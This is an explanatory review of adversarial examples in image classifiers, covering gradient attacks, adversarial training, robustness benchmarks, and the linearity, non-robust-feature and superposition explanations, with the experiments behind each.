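# Superposition, linearity and non-robust features as explanations of adversarial examples

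## What must an explanation of adversarial examples account for?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it although its true class has not changed. The input is usually a photograph. For example, a neural network may label a picture of a cat correctly, but label it a truck after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts that a person can barely see, if at all. Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in 2014. Researchers can now produce such inputs at will and defend against some of them, but they still disagree about the cause. Some attribute the effect to networks' almost linear response to inputs with very many dimensions. Others attribute it to patterns in the data that predict the class but are easy to alter, or, more recently, to the way networks pack many features into few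 dimensions.

### Attacks and defences

The perturbation budget, usually written ε, limits the size of the change, and its meaning depends on how size is measured. The max norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. In a colour image each coordinate is the brightness of one pixel in one colour channel, so a max-norm budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to change every brightness value by up to 8 steps on the usual 255-step scale. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each coordinate. Budgets in the two norms are hard to compare without calculation. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, which gives 3,072 coordinates. An attacker who changes every coordinate by the full 8/255 makes a change of L2 length 1.74 (with brightness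 running from 0 to 1), more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5 that is common for the same images.

Most attacks follow a gradient. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label, and its gradient with respect to the input shows, for each coordinate, which way to move in order to raise the loss. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss; a gradient attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise it. The fast gradient sign method does this in one step, and projected gradient descent (PGD) in many. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the PGD update for the max norm as

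$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^{(t)}$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. The sign function keeps only the direction of each coordinate's gradient, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by $\alpha$. If a coordinate is then more than ε from its original value, the projection Π moves it back to a distance of ε. Stevinson and colleagues take 50 steps of size ε/4 and use five restarts, since a single run can miss a perturbation that exists.

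Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget. A measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack might lower it. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, therefore lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, but ranks models by the lowest accuracy from any known evaluation. For example, one defence on the CIFAR-10 list kept 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack but 7.40% under a more persistent attack.

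A perturbation made for one model can also fool another, so an attacker does not always need access to the target. This is called transfer, and it happens often enough to matter for both security and theory.

The main defence is adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked inputs with their correct labels. Formally, it looks for weights θ that solve

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), y_i)$$

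where $f_\theta$ is the model and δ the perturbation. PGD approximates the inner maximum by attacking the current model on each batch of training images; an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the result. The inner loop is expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite estimates that a robust network takes 3 to 30 times as long to train as an ordinary one.

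### How vulnerable image classifiers are in 2026

Image classifiers trained without a defence have almost no resistance to adversarial examples. The ordinarily trained network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly, but 0.0% under attack at a max-norm budget of 8/255. The 2018 entry from Madry and colleagues, who established PGD-based adversarial training, reached 44.04% under attack. Much of the progress since then has come from larger models and synthetic training images, of which the current leader used 300 million.

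The leaderboard is out of date. Its newest model dates from 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a related benchmark with 100 classes. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) adds results for smaller models, including some on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

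| Images and max-norm budget | Result | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench, top entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Huang and colleagues | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench, top entry | 75.22% | 42.66% |
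| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Bunzel, for the top RobustBench entry | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Huang and colleagues | 76.30% | 56.42% |

Scale has helped a lot on ImageNet. With a billion parameters and a billion training images, Wang and colleagues reached 71.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, well above the leaderboard's best. The lower CIFAR-10 figure from 2026 doesn't mean that robustness has declined, because Huang and colleagues used a smaller model and a fifth of the training epochs that Wu and colleagues used for their record. With Huang's architecture and number of epochs, Wu and colleagues had reached 71.31%.

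All these numbers depend heavily on the perturbation budget. The CIFAR-10 model from Huang and colleagues scores 72.03% at 8/255 and 91.74% at 2/255. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier scaling work in which CIFAR-10 robustness levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images fooled people too. An image that people also misread is arguably not an adversarial example, so 100% may be the wrong target at 8/255, though the best models are still some way below 90%.

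### The facts that need explaining

Vulnerability is only the first thing to explain. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, collect six findings from a decade of experiments:

- Adversarial examples exist for essentially every neural network.
- The perturbations look like unstructured, high-frequency noise and bear no visible resemblance to the class that the attacker wants.
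- They often transfer between models that researchers trained independently.
- Adversarial training takes a lot of computation and lowers clean accuracy.
- Adversarially trained models are easier to interpret, with more internal units that match something a person could name.
- Relabelled training works: a new model that trains on attacked images, each labelled with the class the attack aimed at, learns to classify clean images correctly.

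The loss of clean accuracy in robust models varies widely. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture and found a mean gap of 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, but 17.5 points on CIFAR-100 with a max-norm budget of 8/255. The record CIFAR-10 model from Wu and colleagues has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network on the leaderboard, but it uses a different architecture and far more training data. It still trails the best ordinary models, which reach 99.5%, by almost four points. An explanation should therefore predict a loss that depends on the data and the budget, but it is less clear that it must make the loss unavoidable.

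Adversarial training may give a network units that people can name, but it does not give it the category boundaries that people use. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for pictures on which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers used in these pairs matched people's choices about half the time, but each pair must average 50% because exactly one of its members can match any given answer. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

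### Two meanings of "feature"

The word "feature" does two jobs in this debate, and it is easy to argue at cross purposes by mixing them up.

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that adversarial examples come from non-robust features. They defined a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number, and called it useful if that number correlates with the label. People don't have to be able to recognise a useful feature. For example, the strength of a faint texture would be one if it tended to be higher in pictures of cats than in other pictures. A useful feature is non-robust if an attacker can destroy or reverse its correlation with the label within the budget. This definition refers to images, labels and a budget, and does not depend on neural networks.

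Superposition is an idea from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a network's internals what it computes, and there a feature belongs to a particular network. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, its activations, which one can treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, properties of the input correspond to directions in that space. In the notation of Stevinson and colleagues,

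$$h(x) \approx \sum_j a_j(x)\, v_j$$

where $h(x)$ is the layer's activation vector, $v_j$ the direction for property $j$ and $a_j(x)$ the strength of that property in the input. Their example of a property is "is in French". There is good evidence for such feature directions in many cases: researchers have located them for languages, board-game positions and places, and pushing the activations along them changes what the model outputs. But a feature direction may represent something with no bearing on the label, and a useful feature may have no direction of its own in a given network.

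A layer with two dimensions has room for only two directions at right angles. If it has to represent five properties, it can use five arrows from the centre of a plane, with 72 degrees between neighbours. Projecting the activation onto an arrow gives the reading for that property. An activation of length 1 along one arrow gives a reading of 1 there, but also 0.31 on each of the two neighbouring arrows and −0.81 on each of the two further away. These unwanted readings are interference. They do little harm when only one property is present, since the right arrow still has the highest reading. When several properties are present at once, in a combination that the training data never contained, interference can make the readings misleading.

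This arrangement is called superposition. A layer in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be orthogonal. Stevinson and colleagues also require that the features remain approximately recoverable, as they do in the star. The crowding is easy to find at the output of real networks. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 dimensions, or nearly two classes per dimension. The language model Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 vocabulary items from 4,096 dimensions, or over 31 per dimension. The number of features or classes divided by the number of available dimensions, written k/m, is called the superposition pressure.

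### Three explanations

According to the linear explanation, a network responds to small changes in its input almost as a weighted sum would, so the effects of many tiny changes add up. An attacker can therefore change the output a lot by changing each of thousands of coordinates very slightly.

The non-robust-feature explanation attributes adversarial examples to patterns in the image data that predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network trained only for accuracy will learn to rely on these patterns.

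Under the superposition explanation, adversarial examples arise because a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the feature directions overlap. An attacker can activate many features slightly so that their interference adds up on the feature that determines the class.

Other explanations include some based on the geometry of decision boundaries (the surfaces where a classifier's answer changes). There are also proofs that, for certain high-dimensional data, any classifier with some test error must misclassify points close to most inputs.

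These accounts may not compete. Stevinson and colleagues present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and as a complement to the older explanations. Gorton and Lewis think it may be the primary cause and could, in theory, explain all six findings on their list.

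## How does linearity in high dimensions make small changes effective?

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. An early guess had been that deep networks are extremely nonlinear, so that tiny pockets of error lie close to almost every image. The paper's argument starts from a purely linear model.

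### Many small changes add up

A linear classifier multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and adds up the products. If there are two classes, it chooses between them by whether the total lies above or below a threshold. Write $w$ for the weights and $x$ for the input, so that the total is $w \cdot x$. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\eta$ changes the total by $w \cdot \eta$. Under a max-norm budget ε, the most effective way to raise the total is to increase every coordinate that has a positive weight by ε and decrease every coordinate that has a negative weight by ε. Each coordinate then contributes $\varepsilon |w_i|$, and the contributions all have the same sign:

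$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{n} |w_i| = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

Here $n$ is the number of coordinates and $m$ is the mean absolute weight. The sum grows with $n$, while the budget stays the same.

Suppose the budget is 8/255 and the mean absolute weight is 0.02. With 10 coordinates, the attacker can change the total by only 0.006. With the 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image, the change is 1.9, and with the 150,528 coordinates of a 224 by 224 colour photograph, a common input size for ImageNet models, it is 94. If a change of 1 is enough to cross the threshold, the attack fails with 10 coordinates but succeeds on both images.

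The signs matter as much as the number of coordinates. If an attacker chose each sign at random, most of the contributions would cancel. For the CIFAR-10 image, the typical change would be about 0.035 if the weights were of similar size, which is 55 times smaller than with matched signs. This is why a classifier can tolerate random noise and still fail under an attack of the same size.

Goodfellow and colleagues also gave a reason to regard this as a fault in the classifier. A digital image usually stores brightness in 256 steps and discards anything finer. A classifier should therefore give the same answer for two inputs that differ by less than one step in every coordinate, but a linear classifier with enough coordinates may give different answers.

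### The fast gradient sign method

Neural networks are nonlinear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network of ReLU units is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into regions, and within each region every output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

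Goodfellow and colleagues therefore approximated the loss around an image by a linear function:

$$L(x+\eta, y) \approx L(x,y) + \eta \cdot \nabla_x L(x,y)$$

The gradient now takes the place of the weights, and the same reasoning gives the best perturbation within a max-norm budget:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x,y)\right)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. For a linear classifier with two classes, no other perturbation within the budget raises the loss more. For a network, the method's effectiveness depends on how accurate the linear approximation is. The extra steps of PGD often help against a network, though they would gain nothing against that linear classifier.

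The first tests used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes, to tell 3s from 7s. It made errors on 1.6% of clean images and on 99% of images attacked with a budget of 0.25, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. They then attacked models that distinguish all ten digits, and one that classifies CIFAR-10 images:

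| Model | Images and budget | Error under attack | Mean confidence in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Twelve maxout networks, averaged | MNIST, 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |
| Radial-basis network | MNIST, 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | Rescaled CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

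Softmax regression is a linear classifier for several classes. A maxout network is piecewise linear, since each of its units outputs the largest of several weighted sums. A radial-basis network instead compares the input with stored points and gives a confident answer only close to one of them. The attack fooled it too, on more than half of the images, but its mean confidence in those errors was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean images, which made the errors easy to recognise. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to build deep networks with a similarly nonlinear response, but every version that resisted attack also had a high error on its own training data. They suggested that units that are easy to train are also easy to attack.

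They also varied the size of the perturbation in a fixed direction. The class scores of a maxout network changed nearly piecewise linearly, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of sizes, which does not fit the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. A training experiment also suggested that direction was the important factor. Maxout networks trained on images with random noise of the same max-norm size as the attack still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked images, whereas training on attacked images cut the error to 17.9%.

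The MNIST results are less alarming than the percentages make them seem, because a budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the brightness range, a change people can see. Goodfellow and colleagues considered it fair because the digits are almost purely black and white and remain easy to read. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that the perturbation for 3s and 7s looks roughly like an average 3 minus an average 7, while those for photographs look like noise. The experiment shows that small changes add up in a linear model. It is weaker evidence that the same process explains invisible attacks on photographs, although Goodfellow and colleagues also changed how GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, classified a photograph by shifting each coordinate by about one brightness level.

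### Does vulnerability grow with dimension?

Tanay and Griffin's main objection is that the formula $\varepsilon m n$ gives the effect of the attack but leaves out the original total $w \cdot x$. If an image gains pixels while the typical weights and brightness values stay the same, both quantities grow with $n$. Whether the class changes depends on their ratio, which stays constant.

To test this, Tanay and Griffin enlarged the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, which multiplies the number of coordinates by about 51. At each size they trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier fitted to leave the widest gap between two classes. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took perturbations of L2 length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel,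 so the extra pixels gave the attacker no advantage.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) made a different correction in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*. Weights normally get smaller as inputs get larger. Engineers start training from random weights, scaled so that signals keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. This makes the typical weight proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the effect of an attack grows with $\sqrt{n}$ rather than $n$. In the example above, going from a CIFAR-10 image to a 224 by 224 pixel photograph multiplies the number of coordinates by 49 but the effect by only 7, from 1.9 to 13.5.

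Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the square-root rule for a broad class of untrained ReLU networks, almost regardless of how the layers connect. To test whether the rule also holds after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not depend on the size, but the gradients grew with $\sqrt{n}$ and the networks became more vulnerable. Copied pixels add no information, so the images are unlikely to be the cause. Adversarial training weakened the dependence on size and, when strong enough, removed it, though by then accuracy had begun to fall.

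Both groups enlarged small images, but one found no effect of dimension and the other found a clear one, probably because the weights related differently to the images. When the weights follow a pattern that covers the whole image, as an average 3 minus an average 7 does, each new pixel adds to both the signal and the attack. When the weights are unrelated to the image content, as in an untrained network, contributions to the signal mostly cancel. The attacker's contributions still add up because the attacker matches the sign of each weight, so the ratio of attack to signal grows with $\sqrt{n}$.

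Trained networks seem to lie in between. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found much larger gradients on test images than on training images, and the gap widened with $\sqrt{n}$. They suggested that a network's gradients away from the training images may remain much as they were before training. If so, high dimension makes a mismatch between weights and signal more damaging but does not cause the mismatch.

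In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of image size by shrinking large images. They used pictures of vegetable seeds, pictures of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to the program that made them. They trained 192 networks, with and without defences, each at one size between 64 and 400 pixels per side. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per coordinate that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. Between the smallest and largest sizes, this figure for the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on food and more than twentyfold on the AI-generated pictures.

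The number of coordinates rises 39-fold over that range. The square-root rule predicts a 39-fold fall in the required mean squared change, while a constant ratio predicts no fall. The results for the most robust networks lie between the two. The fall varied far more among undefended networks, from about 7-fold to about 130-fold on the same two sets of pictures. Larger images are therefore easier to attack in practice, but no single rule fits all the networks.

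The experiment also does not isolate linearity. A large photograph contains fine detail that its reduced copy lacks, so networks trained on different image sizes may learn to use different patterns. The effect was largest for the AI-generated pictures, where Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect that the classifier depends on weaker cues. They leave open whether the cause lies in the data or in the design of networks.

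Measurements by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues weaken a rival explanation based on high-dimensional geometry. The proofs behind it assume that each class spreads fairly evenly through the space of possible images. The researchers fitted a box around each class and found that the box's volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of coordinates grew. When they put their estimates into one such proof, its lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example was negative, so it guaranteed nothing. High-dimensional geometry may still contribute, but that theorem does not establish that it does for these images.

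### Are networks linear enough?

The linear approximation must hold, at least roughly, over the whole distance between an image and its attacked version. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every point on a line where a piecewise-linear network switches from one linear piece to the next. They applied it to lines from test images to their fast-gradient-sign versions, and to lines of the same length in random directions.

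The line between an image and its attacked version crossed many boundaries between linear pieces, so the two images did not lie on the same piece. For an ordinarily trained network, the median attack direction crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a random direction. The gradient at the original image was also a poor estimate of the gradients further along the line, with an average error of more than 250%. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption.

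The crossings refute a strict version of the explanation, but small changes can still add up across many crossings if the slope stays roughly the same. The 250% error is more serious because it suggests that the slope often does not. An attack can still succeed with a bad estimate of the slope if the loss rises overall along the chosen direction.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that adversarially trained networks crossed fewer pieces, up to five times fewer in some comparisons. Robust networks were thus more linear than ordinary ones. This is compatible with the claim that networks fail by being too linear, because linearity only lets the small changes add up. The damage depends on how steep the slope is, so a network that is linear and almost flat is robust.

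Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found good evidence that steepness matters. They trained CIFAR-10 networks in several ways, including a direct penalty on the gradient and PGD-based adversarial training. Vulnerability followed the average gradient size almost exactly, whichever method they used. Their attack budget was 0.5% of the brightness range, or about 1.3/255, and a linear approximation should work better at that distance than at the usual 8/255.

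A more demanding test asks whether a linear model can predict how attack success changes when the attacker controls only part of the input. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, derived such a prediction. If an attacker may change only $d$ of the $n$ coordinates, chosen at random, the expected effect on a linear output under a max-norm budget falls from $\varepsilon m n$ to $\varepsilon m d$. The restricted attack then works like an unrestricted one with a budget of $\varepsilon d/n$. More generally, attack success should depend only on

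$$\varepsilon \left(\frac{d}{n}\right)^{1/q}, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

where $p$ identifies the norm that limits the attack. For the max norm $p$ is infinite and $q$ is 1, while for the L2 norm both are 2. An attacker who controls a tenth of the coordinates should therefore need 10 times the usual max-norm budget, but only about 3.2 times the usual L2 budget.

Godfrey and colleagues ran PGD within random subspaces against networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They plotted the success rate against the budget, with one curve for each number of dimensions. When they rescaled the budgets by the formula, the curves almost coincided. The formula worked less well only for $p = 1$, where the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes.

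It would be surprising for strongly nonlinear models to follow a linear formula so closely. The formula describes averages over thousands of images, so irregularities along single paths may largely average out, which could reconcile the close fit with the many crossings. The result is a limited test of the linear explanation, though, because Godfrey and colleagues used random subspaces, whereas a real attacker may choose better ones. They also note that other theoretical work leads to the same L2 scaling. Any account in which small changes have roughly additive effects would predict something similar, whatever causes the slope.

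### Why the weights point where they do

A linear model may have many inputs and still have no adversarial examples. Tanay and Griffin constructed two classes of images of 100 by 100 pixels. In both, the left half was random noise, and the right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A support vector machine learned weights near zero on the left and roughly equal weights on the right. To change the classification, an attacker who follows those weights has to turn the black half grey and then white, and by then the image really belongs to the other class.

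They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. With regularisation, which here means tolerating some training errors in return for a wider gap between the classes, the weights stayed within 3 degrees of the direction that joins the two class averages. Without regularisation, the classifier fitted every training image, including the noise, and its weights turned 87 degrees away from that direction. A barely visible, noise-like perturbation could then fool it. Both classifiers were linear and had the same number of inputs, but their weights pointed in different directions.

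Tanay and Griffin call the mechanism boundary tilting. Images hardly vary in some directions, and if a boundary tilts along one of these directions, almost every image stays on the same side, but the boundary comes much closer to all the images. If the boundary passes midway between the two class averages, its distance from each average is proportional to the cosine of the tilt angle, so a tilt of 87 degrees leaves about 5% of the original distance.

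Accuracy is a poor way to detect this. In one example from Tanay and Griffin, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance across it. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees then changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data.

Tanay and Griffin observed the same pattern with real digits. As they weakened the regularisation of a linear classifier separating 3s from 7s, the angle between its weights and the line joining the class averages grew from 4 to 83 degrees, and the perturbations became smaller and more like noise. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation. They proposed that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting, through a nonlinear form of tilting, but they tested only linear classifiers. Even in linear classifiers, regularisation did not always prevent tilting. When they rescaled the inputs in two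 standard ways before training, the weights again turned almost 90 degrees away from the line between the class averages.

Petersen and Zech (2025), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, give a condition that makes the role of direction explicit. Suppose that a linear rule with weights $\bar{w}$ determines the true class, while the learned classifier has weights $w$, and that both classify an input $x$ in the same way. An adversarial example for $x$ then exists whenever

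$$\frac{|\bar{w} \cdot x|}{\|\bar{w}\|} > \frac{|w \cdot x|}{\|w\|}\, |\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The left side is the distance from $x$ to the true boundary. On the right, the fraction is the distance to the learned boundary, and the cosine reflects how well the two sets of weights agree. The attacker has to move $x$ just beyond the learned boundary, so the perturbation is small when that boundary is close. The number of coordinates does not appear in the condition.

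Petersen and Zech extend the argument to ReLU networks for perturbations that stay within one linear piece. Sotoudeh and Thakur's counts of crossings between pieces suggest that many real attacks don't stay within one, but these attacks can still succeed because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

The linear explanation takes the weights, or the gradient, as given. We can use them to construct an effective perturbation and roughly estimate the damage, but this does not explain why training on ordinary photographs leaves a network with steep slopes in directions that look like noise to people. Possible causes include overfitting, random initial weights that training never corrected, and interference between features in superposition. The non-robust-feature account instead holds that these directions predict the label on new images. If so, a perturbation towards "truck" would contain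 real information about trucks, which we would not expect if the cause were overfitting or leftover randomness.

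## What shows that adversarial perturbations carry predictive features?

If adversarial perturbations contain real information about the classes, a new network should be able to learn the classes from the perturbations alone. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, and the new network learned to classify ordinary photographs fairly well. They took this as evidence that adversarial examples come from non-robust features.

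### Useful and non-robust features

The formal definitions assume two classes, say cats and dogs, with the label $y$ equal to 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature $f$ so that its average over the data is 0 and its average square is 1. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The product is positive whenever the sign of the feature matches the label, so a useful feature tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs.

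A feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. The infimum means that the attacker chooses, for each image, the perturbation that makes the product as low as possible. A robustly useful feature still points to the right class on average under these perturbations.

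A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. An attacker can therefore make the feature's correlation with the true label negative on average, so that it becomes evidence for the wrong class.

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived a formula that makes the definitions easy to apply to linear features. If $f(x) = a \cdot x / s$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square value of $a \cdot x$, then

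$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] - \varepsilon\, \frac{\|a\|_*}{s}$$

For a max-norm budget, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and for an L2 budget it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If the feature depends on a single coordinate with a weight of 1, both are 1.

Suppose that coordinates A and B are each measured relative to their overall average. A has a mean of 0.2 in pictures of cats and −0.2 in pictures of dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.2 within each class. B has means of 0.01 and −0.01, with a standard deviation of 0.01. Both have a usefulness of 0.71. Under a max-norm budget of 0.03, or roughly 8/255, A's usefulness falls to 0.60 and B's falls to −1.41. B is therefore a non-robust feature at this budget, though it would be robust at any budget below 0.01.

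Ordinary training does not favour robust features over non-robust ones, because both predict the label equally well. Adversarial training penalises reliance on non-robust features, and so discards information that helps on clean images. The account therefore predicts that robust networks will often lose some clean accuracy and need more training data, which fits the results from defended models.

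### Training on images with the wrong labels

The definitions don't tell us whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, or whether attacks exploit them. To find out, Ilyas and colleagues built training sets in which, as far as possible, only such features could teach a network anything correct. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to find a small perturbation that makes the network assign the image to that class.
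3. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on clean images with their correct labels.

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5 and Restricted ImageNet with an L2 budget of 3. Restricted ImageNet sorts some of the ImageNet classes into nine broad groups, such as dogs, birds and insects. To a person, the new training sets look like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.

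In the random-target set, a picture of a cat is equally likely to receive any label, so its visible content is unrelated to the label. In the fixed-target set, every image receives the label of the next class in the list, so in CIFAR-10 every cat is labeled "deer" and every dog "frog".

| Training set | CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet, clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
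| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Restricted ImageNet, a network that always answered "dog" could be right more than half the time, because dogs account for 118 of the dataset's 203 original classes. But neither relabelled set would teach a network to do that, since the random labels are evenly spread and the fixed rule gives pictures of dogs some other label.

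The fixed-target accuracies are lower, but they are stronger evidence. In the fixed-target training set, robust features are highly predictive of the labels, but the associations are wrong for clean images. A network could fit the CIFAR-10 version by labelling anything shaped like a cat "deer", but it would then misclassify every clean cat. To score well on clean images, it has to rely on the perturbations even though an easily visible pattern predicts the same training labels.

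Ilyas and colleagues measured how often the network followed the visible pattern instead. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it gave the correct label 43.7% of the time and the next class's label 16.2% of the time. They repeated the experiment with perturbations made for an adversarially trained network, which should contain few non-robust features. A network trained on the resulting images gave the correct label for 5.8% of clean images and the next class's label for 65.5%. The original images and the relabelling rule were the same in both experiments, so the difference must come from the perturbations.

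The result has held up well. The random-target and fixed-target networks also reached 55% and 44% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, a later test set of new photographs, so they are unlikely to have merely adapted to the usual test images. When the online journal Distill invited other researchers to examine the work, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran each reimplemented the fixed-target experiment and reproduced the result, although both had been sceptical at first (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019, *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*).

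This is hard to reconcile with the idea that overfitting alone causes adversarial examples. Suppose a classifier puts a large weight on a coordinate that happened to match the training labels but is noise in new images. An attacker can fool the classifier by changing that coordinate. A second classifier trained on the attacked images would learn to rely on the same coordinate, and would do no better than chance on clean images. The boundary tilting that Tanay and Griffin attribute to overfitting would have the same result.

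### How much do robust features contribute?

Random labels make robust features uninformative before the attack, but the attack can make them slightly informative again. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a robust feature that equals 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and an attacker who can change it by 0.1. After an attack with random targets, the feature is 1.1 for cats with the target "cat" and 0.9 for cats with the target "dog". For dogs, it is −0.9 with the target "cat" and −1.1 with the target "dog". The images labelled "cat" now average 0.1, and those labelled "dog" average −0.1. A new network could learn the correct rule from this small difference, without using any non-robust feature.

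*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured how much accuracy this effect could produce on CIFAR-10. Goh trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled sets using only the ten features of a robust linear classifier, whose robustness can be verified by calculation. With random targets, the new classifier correctly classified 23.5% of clean test images, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

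Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but 88% matches the original result for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 result is 63.3%, so robust features alone can reproduce about a quarter of the accuracy above chance. The true share may be larger, because a linear classifier can use only simple features. The random-target result therefore doesn't reliably measure how much non-robust features contribute.

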